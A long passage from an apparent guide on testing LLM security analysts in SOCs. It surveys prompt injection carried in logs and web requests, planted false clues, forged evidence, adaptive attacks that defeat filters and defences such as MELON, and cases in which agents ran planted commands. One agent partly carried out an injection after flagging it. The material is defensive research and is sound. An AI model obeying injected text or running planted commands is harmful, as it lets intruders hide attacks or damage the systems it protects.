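The same researchers built a defence called AIOpsShield, which hides outsiders' text from the agent. Before the agent goes into service, AIOpsShield sends a harmless string to every input it can find and traces it through the telemetry. A SOC can do the same with its own SIEM. AIOpsShield then builds a template for each kind of entry that contains the string, separating the fixed parts from the parts an outsider can fill in. A language model writes many of the templates, and the researchers recommend that a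 person check them.

Once the agent is running, AIOpsShield replaces the outsider's text with a label such as "User#12". The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still see that one username failed 40 times. People can still access the original logs.

AIOpsShield produced 228 templates for the three applications, and none of the repeated attacks succeeded. It can still fail if the setup phase misses an input or if an entry has no regular structure. To measure how AIOpsShield affects normal performance, the researchers gave an agent 12 fault-finding tasks three times each, without an attack. The agent succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without AIOpsShield and 17 of 36 with it.

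That is a small loss, but the test wasn't very sensitive. The agent never solved five of the 12 tasks under either condition, so those five couldn't reveal any loss. All 12 involved either a misconfigured port or a missing database user, which an agent wouldn't normally diagnose from what a visitor typed.

AIOpsShield depends on the premise that text from outsiders matters little to the agent's work. This may be true when a server has a misconfigured port, but it often isn't in security. Pandey and Bhujang describe security logs as records of adversarial interaction. *Beyond Collection* (2026), a study of logging standards, requires traces of the exploit in web or network logs, among other evidence, before it counts an attack as detected. *From Production SIEM to Reusable Cybersecurity Artifacts* (2026) includes command lines among the fields an investigation needs. The premise holds for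 some kinds of evidence and fails for others:

| Evidence | What the agent would see through AIOpsShield |
|---|---|
| 500 failed logins with one username | The same label 500 times, so the pattern survives |
| An exploit in a web request | A label in place of the exploit |
| The name of an attack tool in the User-Agent | A label in place of the name |
| A forged source address | The false address, because the test string can't appear in that field |

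The last row means that AIOpsShield wouldn't have helped against the Tor attack. For the middle two rows, a SOC could run a conventional detection rule on the original text and give the LLM analyst only the result, such as "matches a rule for database attacks". This preserves evidence of known attacks but may lose evidence of a new exploit that no rule matches.

*Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) proposes a compromise for cloud logs. It would separate the fields that the cloud provider fills in from those the client supplies, then shorten the client's text and mark it clearly as data before the model reads it. This would preserve more evidence for the agent but also leave more risk. The paper says its own system doesn't do this yet, so it gives no results for this approach.

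### Evidence planted to waste an investigation

False evidence can slow an agent down even if it doesn't change the final answer. Golinelli, Drago and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AgentLSD* with 11 web hacking puzzles, where an agent must exploit a deliberately vulnerable site to find a hidden code called a flag. They planted one false clue at a time, such as a link to a fake administrator's page or an example of a fake flag, and left the real solution unchanged.

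Without false clues, six models found 136 flags in 330 attempts, or about 41%. The researchers then tested 14 false clues on the three strongest models they ran themselves, and the five most damaging clues on GPT-5. They analysed only puzzles that the models could usually solve, so that a failure was more likely to be due to the clue.

The models differed widely. Gemma-4 31B kept almost all its successes, whereas GPT-OSS 120B lost between half and two-thirds of its successes when given the two most damaging kinds of clue. GPT-5 also lost some. Agents that still found the flag typically took about 20 more turns (calls to the language model). In one puzzle that had taken Gemma about 10 turns, a false clue added 39 more, although Gemma still solved it every time. In a SOC, that delay would give an intruder more time.

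Falling for a clue was often less damaging than staying with it:

| Model | Runs in which it followed a false clue | Solved after following one | Solved without following one |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 57% | 87% | 85% |
| Gemma-4 31B | 39% | 70% | 92% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 47% | 28% | 65% |

DeepSeek followed false clues most often but recovered. GPT-OSS spent a median of about 14 steps on them, compared with about 4 for the other two models. The last two columns don't prove that following a clue caused the failures, since an agent that is already struggling may be more likely to follow one.

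Golinelli and colleagues warn against assuming that these effects would be the same size in production systems. The agents were attacking small websites, not investigating intrusions, and nobody had told them to expect deception. The researchers ran only five trials of each combination, with no significance tests and no control that added harmless text of similar length. Still, a SOC's investigation could go wrong in a similar way. In the researchers' example, a forged log entry marks an incident as resolved, which might lead an agent to stop investigating. They suggest requiring agents to find independent evidence before accepting such a claim and to give up on leads that produce nothing, but they haven't tested either measure.

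### Replaying old incidents with altered evidence

A SOC can combine these attacks in one test by replaying incidents whose answers it already knows. The tester needs a copy of the tool that can search stored records but can't carry out containment actions.

1. *Choose the incidents.* They should include real intrusions and false alarms. *From Production SIEM to Reusable Cybersecurity Artifacts* describes how to turn real SIEM records into test material by replacing names consistently while preserving the technical fields.
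2. *List the evidence for each finding.* The SOC's list of who can write to each input shows which of these records an attacker could have falsified. *An Empirical Study of Observability Limits in Advanced Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2026) provides a model for the rest of this step by checking which parts of an attack each source can reveal alone.
3. *Make altered copies.* Each copy changes only what the imagined attacker could have changed. Someone who can only send web requests, for example, can't delete records from a laptop.
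4. *Add a control.* Another copy leaves out the same number of harmless records.
5. *Run every copy several times.* The tester records the verdict, the action the tool proposes and every source it consults.

For the malicious invoice that opened on the accounts department's laptop, the copies might look like this:

| Copy | Change | What the tool should do |
|---|---|---|
| Forged | A note in the laptop's log says IT has already removed the malware | Check the IT department's own records before closing the case |
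| Removed | The laptop's record of the download is missing | Look for the connection in the firewall's log, and report the gap |
| Delayed | The download record arrives an hour after the verdict | Reopen the case |
| Framed | Forged requests appear to come from a supplier | Find out whether any connection was completed before proposing a block |
| Control | An equal number of harmless records are missing | Reach the same verdict as on the original |

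Altering the records can change the correct answer. If no remaining record shows the download, the tool has no evidence that it happened, and a verdict of "malicious" would be right only by luck. The tester should then expect the tool to report that the evidence is insufficient and to name the missing source. Wang and colleagues account for this by working out which of the attacker's actions an investigator could still establish from each altered set of records.

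The control matters because agents' results vary from run to run. When Wang and colleagues removed the evidence for one selected action, the share of other attack actions that eleven models supported with citations fell by 3.1 percentage points. In the control, which removed the same number of harmless records, it fell by 2.9 points. Without that comparison, the 3.1-point drop would have looked like damage from the attack.

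An overall score can also stay nearly the same while the findings behind it change. When the agents had only endpoint records, their coverage of the actions they could still establish dropped 1.6 points, from 27.5% to 25.9%. The drop was small because they covered some new actions, but they no longer supported 35.5% of the actions they had covered with full records. A SOC should compare individual findings, because a missing one might have justified isolating a machine.

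The list of sources a tool consulted can explain why it failed. In one of the benchmark's cases, the web server had created an intruder's file, and the endpoint records proved it. The agent found this proof when it had the full records, but when it had only the endpoint records, it searched for an unavailable web log and never reached the proof in the records it had. A tool that fails this way needs a better way to choose its next source, and more logging wouldn't help.

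A source counts as independent only if the attacker couldn't have written to it with the access they already had. Such a source doesn't always exist. In the ten intrusions, endpoint and network records could each establish the same action in only 25.3% of cases. In the rest, neither could fully confirm the other. The SOC can use the replay to find these gaps, then either add a source or require human approval for any action that relies on a single source.

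The number of runs also limits what the SOC can conclude. If the tool handles all ten of ten forged incidents correctly, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level.

No log will reveal an attack like the one Enriquez staged against Defender, because endpoint, network and sign-in records would all accurately show the suspicious activity. The replay should include such a case to check whether the tool requests confirmation from the employee, by telephone or in person, before it disables the account.

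## Testing language-model analysts for prompt injection

A forged log entry misleads a tool by giving it false evidence, whereas prompt injection can make a language model obey text it was only meant to examine. A SOC can test for this fairly cheaply, but good results are easy to get and hard to interpret because they depend on which text the testers plant, how often they try, and whether they change the text after it fails.

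### Why a model can't separate instructions from data

Websites had a similar problem with databases, which take commands in a language called SQL. In an SQL injection attack, a visitor types a fragment of SQL into a form. A badly written site pastes the fragment into its own command, and the database runs both. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database treats the text only as data.

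*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, warns against comparing the two attacks. It argues that language models have nothing like a parameterised query. A model receives the developer's instructions and the log as one sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and predicts which token is likely to come next. Developers can put tags around the log and train the model to give less weight to any instructions inside them. This makes the model less likely to follow them, but it still processes the tags, the developer's instructions and the log in the same way.

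David C doubts that anyone will ever fully solve prompt injection and suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with special privileges that an unprivileged user tricks into misusing them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but a language model will always carry some risk, so it may be a poor choice for a system that can't tolerate that risk. According to Help Net Security, OWASP's 2026 report on AI agents gives the same cause for prompt injection and links it to six of the report's ten risk categories.

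Logs make prompt injection harder to prevent. An attacker targeting an office assistant has to get it to read a document that contains the injected text. In a security operations center (SOC), as Pandey and Bhujang point out, the web request that attacks a site can also carry the injected text, and the logging system is supposed to record such requests. The SOC can't simply discard records that contain suspicious text, because intruders could then hide an attack by adding a suspicious sentence to it.

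An instruction to an AI analyst in the username field gives the SOC good evidence of an attack, because ordinary visitors don't type such messages there. The tool should ignore the instruction and report it, and a test should score both.

### Which kinds of text change the verdict

Pandey and Bhujang tested an LLM analyst on three tasks: labelling a log, summarising it and recommending a response. For each condition they used 200 artificial logs, 120 of them malicious, and added text to one attacker-controlled field in each malicious log. They tried four kinds of text:

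- direct orders to ignore earlier instructions
- false claims of authority, such as a note that appears to come from a SOC administrator
- imitated log structure, which makes the log seem to end and an official verdict seem to follow
- orders disguised as encoded data

They tested each kind of text with no defence and with each of three defences. Structured prompting puts tags around each field and warns the model that the contents are untrusted. The other two combine structured prompting with either a filter that removes suspicious phrases or a fixed set of permitted answers. Across three tasks, this made 48 conditions. The table shows how often the two most effective kinds of text succeeded.

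| Task and injected text | No defence | Structured prompting | With phrase filter | With fixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label, false authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Label, imitated structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summary, false authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summary, imitated structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Recommendation, false authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
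| Recommendation, imitated structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

Direct orders, like the one Check Point found in real malware, never made the analyst label a malicious log benign and succeeded at most 15% of the time on the other tasks. Disguised orders always failed, which makes them a useful control. The analyst handled those logs correctly, so its other failures probably came from the content of the injected text.

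Most of the corrupted summaries left out the attack or played it down. Pandey and Bhujang warn that a monitor that checks only for the label "benign" would miss nearly all of them. However, their example of a corrupted summary says that the log "has been classified as benign", so they may have undercounted explicit labels.

On average, attacks succeeded 26.6% of the time without defences and 11.8% with fixed answers, the strongest defence overall. These averages include the two kinds of text that rarely worked. An attacker who used only the other two would have succeeded about half the time without defences and nearly a quarter of the time with fixed answers.

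Fixed answers did worse than structured prompting alone when the text falsely claimed authority and the task was to label the log (33% against 15%). The gap is about twice the margin of error, so chance is an unlikely cause. The model reads the false claim before it answers, so restricting the answer can't undo the claim's effect on its judgment. That explains why the restriction might not help, but not why it would do harm. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that when the model had to choose between two labels, the text's claim to come from an administrator tipped more decisions towards "benign". But their description of the method gives three labels, including "suspicious", which the model could have chosen instead. They didn't test their explanation by changing only the number of labels. A SOC should measure the effect of each added defence separately, because a new one can weaken the others.

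The tests used only GPT-4o mini, which was already old when the paper appeared in May 2026, and the logs lacked the truncation and parsing errors of real ones. A simple simulator that the researchers based on earlier studies predicted that direct orders would suppress 92% of detections when there were no defences, but they actually suppressed 0%. The percentages from the tests may be just as inaccurate for newer models.

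### Noticing an injection and resisting it

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models in April 2026 as agents that debug cloud systems. The agents could read logs and issue commands, which the test software intercepted. Each model had 160 runs, five for each of 32 malicious texts, and the prompt invited it to fix problems. An attack counted as a success if the agent's first dangerous command exactly matched the planted one.

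| Model | Ran the planted command | Ran any dangerous command | Noticed the injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 9% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 9% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 10% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 72% |

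Opus detected more injections than Sonnet but sometimes ran the planted command, which Sonnet never did. In one case, Gemini identified a planted command as suspicious, removed the part that would have sent data to an outside address, and ran the rest, which changed a production setting. A SOC should therefore score what the agent does, and fail an agent that warns of an injection but still carries out part of it.

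The rates in the column for any dangerous command should be compared with those on harmless logs. Sonnet ran no dangerous commands in 50 runs on harmless logs, so the planted text probably influenced the ones it ran under attack. Opus ran them in 18% of runs on harmless logs and 15.6% of runs under attack, so its results provide no evidence that the attack had any effect. Llama ran them in 44% of runs on harmless logs, which would be a good reason not to give it tools that can run them, even if there were no risk of attack.

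Plausible wording mattered here too. In five runs each, GPT-4o always resisted one obvious injection but always obeyed a second injection that cited a made-up internal procedure. When the prompt told the agents to report their findings and not carry out fixes, seven of the eight ran the planted command in fewer than 2% of runs, but Llama still did so in 30%. The instruction greatly reduces the risk for most models, but removing the command tool would stop an agent from running commands even if it disregarded the instruction.

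Shah also tested injection filters, which are classifiers that inspect text for hidden instructions. Microsoft's filter caught 1 of the 32 texts and Google's caught none. An open-source filter from Protect AI caught one and also flagged a harmless log. Amazon's filter didn't inspect text that arrived through tools. The filters caught the same texts when they appeared without the surrounding log, so a vendor can truthfully say that its filter detects an injection that it would miss in a SIEM. The filters tested against AIOpsDoom's false diagnoses had done little better. A SOC should test a filter on complete records, in the form its own systems deliver them.

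These were debugging agents with unusually broad powers, and one researcher designed the texts, so the percentages are likely to differ for a SOC tool that can only search logs and recommend a response.

### What zero successes can show

Sonnet's result of no successes in 160 runs doesn't mean that its true failure rate is zero. If each run had an independent chance $p$ of failure, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ runs would be $(1-p)^n$. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is the value of $p$ at which this chance drops to 2.5%:

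$$p = 1 - 0.025^{1/n}$$

For 160 runs this gives 2.3%, the figure that Shah reports. But the test used only 32 different texts. If a model that resists a text once nearly always resists it again, the four repeats add little information, and $n$ should be closer to 32. The upper bound is then about 11%. (The bound of 26% for the ten forged incidents was one-sided. One-sided bounds here would be 1.9% and 9%.)

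The lower figure describes how often these particular texts might work if repeated. A SOC usually wants to know how often new texts might work, and 11% is the safer bound for that. To lower that bound to 1%, it would need to test about 370 different texts and see no successful injections. Even then, the bound would apply only to attackers whose texts resemble the tester's.

### Results for the newest models

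AI developers now publish prompt-injection results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 uses a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with the British and American governments' AI institutes and several developers. The benchmark contains 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, which the builders chose because they worked on several models. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The rates for GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, two less capable versions, were 30.4% and 43.9%.

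OpenAI's own test ranks those three in the opposite order. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives average attack success rates of 3.77% against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. These differences are small, and the two tests use different attacks. But a SOC that used only one test to choose among the three would pick the model that did worst on the other. The same article reports that only about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which the user types the malicious text, succeeded against Sol. That figure is little help in judging an LLM analyst, which receives attackers' text indirectly.

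OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the failure rate against indirect attacks fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. The attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also uses to train its models, so the improvement may be smaller against attackers who use other methods. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 failed in all 129 of Anthropic's browser scenarios. By the formula above, the true attack success rate in such scenarios could still be as high as 2.8%.

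The newest models are clearly harder to attack than their predecessors. But these tests cover jobs such as coding, browsing and using a computer, and none covers judging security logs, so a SOC has to test that itself.

A low success rate per attempt can also be misleading, because an attacker can add text to a web request for free. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is

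$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

Real injection attempts aren't independent, since a model that resists one text often resists similar ones. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and VentureBeat report results for two older models that show how real attempts differ from independent ones. The table compares those results with newer ones from Anthropic's card.

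| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Almost 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

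Treating attempts as independent therefore overstates the danger, although repeated attempts still help the attacker a lot. The attacker's chances also depend on the setting. According to VentureBeat, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but attackers usually succeeded eventually when it operated a graphical interface.

The average success rate of attacks can also be low when a few scenarios are very weak. Anthropic gave an automated attacker 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Only 0.56% of attempts succeeded against Opus 5 when it reasoned before acting, but at least one succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, about 27 scenarios would have had at least one success. Anthropic's additional safeguards, which inspect text from tools for injected instructions, reduced the number of scenarios with a success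 from 13 to four. A SOC should report both the average success rate and the number of scenarios with at least one success, because a tool that fails on one common type of alert may still have an excellent average.

The number of successes an attacker needs depends on the goal. One may be enough to cause a harmful containment action. To hide an intrusion that raises five alerts, the attacker has to suppress all five. With a 33% chance for each, the chance of suppressing them all would be only 0.4% if they were independent. It would be much higher if text that worked on one alert also worked on the others, or if the tool combined the alerts into one case and wrote a single summary. The SOC should test whole cases as well as single records.

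### Attackers who change the text after it fails

Pandey and Bhujang and Shah used fixed sets of text. A real attacker can study a defence and rewrite whatever it stops. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences this way, some built against prompt injection and some against users who try to make a model break its own rules. In the original evaluations, attacks on most of these defences had success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

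The attacker works in a loop, writing several texts, running them against the defended system, scoring the results and using the most promising texts to write the next batch. Either a language model or a person can do the writing.

Two of the defences resemble the structured prompting that Pandey and Bhujang tested. Spotlighting uses markers to distinguish trusted from untrusted text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to resist injections, the success rate was 2% for fixed attacks and 96% for adaptive ones.

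Filters didn't do much better. The attacks got past three of the four filters more than 90% of the time, including Google's, and past the fourth 71% of the time. Many successful texts looked like ordinary office rules, for example by describing the attacker's goal as a step the user's request required. A filter strict enough to block such text would also block a lot of legitimate text. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against careless attackers.

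Attackers succeeded more often when they knew how a defence worked. One defence, MELON, runs the model a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the model makes the same tool calls again. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about MELON, and 95% of the time when the attacker knew how it worked and wrote text that had a different effect in the second run. People also did better than automated search. In a competition with more than 500 participants, they broke every scenario in a selected group, whereas the automated search broke 69%.

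These attackers could see the model's output and sometimes the filter's score, whereas an intruder targeting a SOC may learn only whether their access still works. But the intruder might practise on another copy of the product or on the same underlying model. Failed attempts also leave traces, and David C recommends monitoring failed tool calls because attackers will probably have to refine their text before it works.

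A SOC can run a small adaptive test on a copy of its tool that can't carry out containment actions:

1. The SOC gives the tester the system prompt and a description of every defence.
2. The tester adds text to records of known attacks, in fields that an outsider could write, and sends them through the whole pipeline.
3. After each failure, the tester reads the tool's output and rewrites the text, up to a fixed limit such as 200 attempts per scenario.
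4. The tester records the number of attempts before the first success, and the share of scenarios with at least one success.
5. Someone else checks the successes by hand. Nasr and colleagues found that automated attackers sometimes earned high scores by exploiting the scoring method, for example by repeating a phrase many times.

The successful texts are worth keeping because the SOC can run them again after every update. The next test also needs new texts, since a vendor may block the old ones without fixing the underlying weakness. Passing even a thorough test shows only that the testers didn't break the defence within the attempts allowed.

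### Keeping outsiders' text away from decisions

If testers can't show that a model will resist every prompt injection, the remaining option is to limit what a deceived model can affect. David C passes on a simple rule, from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model processing someone's text should have only that person's privileges. For example, a stranger who fails to log in can't isolate a laptop from the network, so a model that reads the stranger's username shouldn't be able to either.

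Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from a similar principle. Once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences. They describe six designs that achieve this to different degrees, and a SOC might use three of them like this:

| Design | How a SOC might use it | What it gives up or leaves open |
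|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model turns an analyst's request into one of several prepared searches, and never sees the results | It can't judge evidence |
| Plan, then execute | The model chooses its searches and actions before it reads any logs | Injected text can't add an action, but can change what a report contains |
| Map-reduce | A separate model judges each record and returns only a fixed value, which ordinary software combines with the others | A record can't change the verdict on another record, but can falsify its own |

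The weakness of the last design matters more in a SOC than in an office. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that searches a set of files for invoices. A malicious file can trick the model into calling it an invoice, but the attacker gains little, since they could have planted a real invoice instead. In a SOC, an intruder whose text tricks the model into labelling a record benign has succeeded in suppressing it, even if the text can't affect anything else.

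CaMeL, a more flexible design that researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, uses two models. A privileged model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but can't use tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and can check a security policy before each tool call.

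For the invoice on the accounts department's laptop, the program might fetch the attachment, ask the quarantined model whether it is malicious, isolate the laptop if the answer is yes and close the alert if it is no. Text in the attachment can't add a step that disables an administrator's account, because the program contains no such step. But it can cause the quarantined model to answer no. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this "branch steering" and doesn't count it as a breach of the design, though it could lead a SOC to miss an intrusion.

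The design also makes agents less capable. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's performance on ordinary tasks as comparable to that of an undefended agent, but Peters-Gill and colleagues measured a substantial loss in teams of agents. On a set of industrial tasks, CaMeL reduced the success rate of five models by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. One difficulty is that the privileged model has to write its program before seeing any data, so the researchers had to document the format of every tool's output in advance. The loss may be larger in security investigations than in most tasks, because what an analyst searches for next often depends on what the last search found. CaMeL is probably better suited to alerts that always need the same checks.

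On a separate security benchmark, CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. The effect varied widely between models. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, while GPT-4.1's rate dropped from 36.1% to 0.5%. All the remaining successes happened when one agent passed work to another. The first agent kept an outsider's text away from its privileged model but then included that text in a request to a second agent, whose privileged model treated the whole request as trusted. Cursor had similarly treated the false finding from Sentry's agent as trusted.

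Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. None of the 949 attacks on each model then succeeded. On the industrial tasks, the fix lowered scores by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest models.

None of these designs ensures that the verdict is right. Pandey and Bhujang recommend making the model cite the specific fields that support any benign verdict, and forbidding it from recommending inaction unless software can check the evidence. A SOC could go further by checking those fields against its list of who can write to each input, and letting the tool close an alert only if the verdict also rests on a field that an outsider couldn't have written.

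The rule would leave more alerts open for people to review, and an attacker could exploit it to create extra work. Nobody appears to have published a test of the rule on a SOC tool. A SOC could measure its value by repeating the adaptive test with and without it, then comparing how many real intrusions the tool closes and how many harmless alerts it leaves open in each case.

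## Deciding which actions the tool may take without approval

These tests show a SOC roughly how often its tool is wrong and how hard it is to deceive. Because the tool will still make mistakes, the SOC has to choose which containment actions the tool may take without approval. That choice depends on how much harm each action does when the tool is wrong, and on what an intruder can do while the tool waits for approval.

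### The case for acting at once

People who favour letting the tool act without approval point to how fast attackers now move. In criminal intrusions in 2025, CrowdStrike found that intruders took an average of 29 minutes to get beyond the first foothold, a 65% increase in speed over 2024. In one intrusion, data began leaving the network within four minutes. Palo Alto Networks' *Adversaries leverage AI to accelerate attacks, exploiting identity weakness and enterprise complexity* (2026) gives 72 minutes from first access to data theft in the fastest attacks. According to KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026), that figure is for the fastest quarter of intrusions, which took 285 minutes a year earlier.

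*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports on investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. One criminal group often breaks in and then hands its access to another. The median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group increasingly installs the second group's malware during the break-in. The second group can then connect whenever it chooses, so the damage doesn't necessarily start after 22 seconds. Kutscher concludes that SOCs should treat a routine malware alert as a warning of a second intrusion, and clean up before anyone exploits the first.

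The harm from waiting for approval depends on what the intruder reaches in the meantime. Kutscher describes ransomware groups that attack backups, identity services and the systems that manage virtual machines, so that victims can't recover without paying or rebuilding. A delay that lets an intruder reach the backups could do far more harm than one that lets them reach a second laptop.

All three companies sell incident response or security products, and none of these figures measures how long approval takes or how much damage occurs during it. If the alert came early, an analyst who answers in ten minutes would beat the average intruder but not the fastest. If nobody is on duty overnight, the intruder has until morning. But Kutscher reports that intrusions go undetected for a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before, and saving ten minutes on approval matters little when the intruder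 has already had two weeks. The case for skipping approval to save time is therefore strongest when an alert comes early in an intrusion and nobody is available to answer it.

### What six national agencies recommend

On 1 May 2026, the American agency CISA (2026) announced guidance written with the US National Security Agency and the national cyber security centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The official text, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), covers AI agents in general. It advises organisations to use them only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. It also recommends controls that prevent an agent approved for low-risk work from moving on to riskier work by itself.

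The agencies want the people who design or operate the system, not the agent, to decide when an action needs a person's consent. They also say the agent shouldn't carry out high-impact actions without prior human approval. Their examples of steps where errors have serious consequences include system resets and the deletion of critical records. They suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. If the agents all read the same record, however, their agreement offers little protection against forged evidence.

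The agencies ask for a way to undo what an agent has done, and for a risk assessment that classifies actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Until standards and testing methods mature, they recommend putting "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

The guidance doesn't settle whether isolating a laptop counts as low-risk. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) comes closer to an answer. It recommends limiting autonomous actions to those that are "narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible", and suggests AI could run several response playbooks at machine speed while people oversee high-impact decisions. But it also recommends human approval for any "state-changing" action, which includes every containment action. The most sensible reading is that a SOC may approve a narrow kind of action in advance, such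 as isolating an ordinary laptop for an hour, and must approve everything else case by case.

In July, after OpenAI models got into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the advice on approval points and reversible actions. It still described agents as a potential "force multiplier" for cyber defenders. The agencies support their advice with hypothetical scenarios and give no data on how well approval works. Like the vendors, the agencies leave room for isolating a laptop automatically, but their advice is hard to reconcile with a default setting that lets software disable an administrator's account.

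### Weighing a false action against a missed attack

A simple rule can show how sure the tool should be before it acts. Let $p$ be the probability that an attack is real, $F$ the cost of a false action, and $M$ the loss from failing to act. Acting has an expected cost of $(1-p)F$, because the action is false with probability $1-p$. Doing nothing has an expected cost of $pM$. Acting is cheaper when $(1-p)F < pM$, which rearranges to

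$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

The table applies this to two machines, using invented figures. A domain controller is a server that manages sign-ins for a Windows network.

| Machine to isolate | Cost of a false action ($F$) | Loss from failing to act ($M$) | Act when $p$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | $500 | $20,000 | 2.4% |
| Domain controller | $500,000 | $2 million | 20% |

The threshold for isolating a laptop is low because a missed attack costs 40 times as much as a false isolation. The tool could be wrong 40 times for each time it is right and still break even. The detector with 9% precision in the earlier example is well above this threshold, yet it would isolate about 1,000 healthy machines a day. A help desk couldn't handle that many, so the thousandth isolation would cost much more than $500. The rule doesn't account for this increase because it is applied to each action separately.

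It also counts $F$ only when the alarm is false, but an isolated domain controller can't handle sign-ins even if the attack was real. If the company incurs $F$ either way, the threshold becomes $F/M$, which is 2.5% for the laptop and 25% for the domain controller.

The bigger problem is that a tool that doesn't act will usually ask someone rather than do nothing. $M$ should then include only the extra damage done while the tool waits, assuming the person decides correctly. If an analyst answers in ten minutes and a real intruder would do another $1,000 of damage in that time, the laptop threshold rises to 500 / (500 + 1,000), or 33%. At night, when an answer may take hours, the threshold falls back towards 2.4%. A SOC could reasonably let the tool isolate laptops without approval at night but require approval during the day.

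### When the attacker can change the probability

The rule works only if $p$ is a fair estimate, and the tool calculates $p$ from evidence that an attacker may have written or staged. Suppose 95 of the last 100 alerts with a certain pattern of sign-ins were real attacks. If an attacker who knows the pattern reproduces it on the domain controller, the tool estimates a 95% chance of a real attack, far above the 20% threshold, and isolates the server at a cost of $500,000. The 95 real attacks came from intruders trying to avoid detection, so the past alerts don't show how often the pattern means a real threat to the server when someone is trying to set off the alarm.

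Raising the threshold to 98% might only make the attacker stage more evidence. The attacker also chooses the target, and will choose one where a false action does the most damage. For suppression, the attacker instead pushes the estimate for a real intrusion below 2.4%.

Even a correct estimate may not help. In Enriquez's test of Defender, the suspicious behaviour was real, and the damage came from the response.

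A cap limits the damage without relying on the estimate. If the tool can take at most $n$ actions an hour, each costing at most $c$, and people need $h$ hours to notice and stop it, an attacker can make it cause at most $nch$ of damage. For example, five laptop isolations an hour at $500 each would cost $10,000 over four hours. One false isolation of the domain controller would cost 50 times as much, so the SOC must limit the cost of each action as well as the number of actions.

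The bound holds only if the SOC has estimated the costs correctly. Isolating five laptops may cost far more than $2,500 if they belong to the payroll team on payday. The cap also limits only the harm the tool does. An attacker could stage five decoys to use up the hour's allowance before starting the real intrusion. If ransomware reached 200 laptops, the tool would isolate five and leave 195 connected. When the tool reaches its cap, it should call a person who can lift the cap for that incident with a single decision.

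### How agents behave when they are free to act

Most tests of LLM analysts check whether they classify an alert correctly. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tests what agents do when they can also contain the threat. Each episode is a simulated incident of up to 15 steps. A second language model plays the attacker and chooses from a limited set of moves. It sends a phishing email, uses the stolen password, moves to another machine, reaches the data and tries to remove it. The attack continues while the agent investigates, unless the agent contains it.

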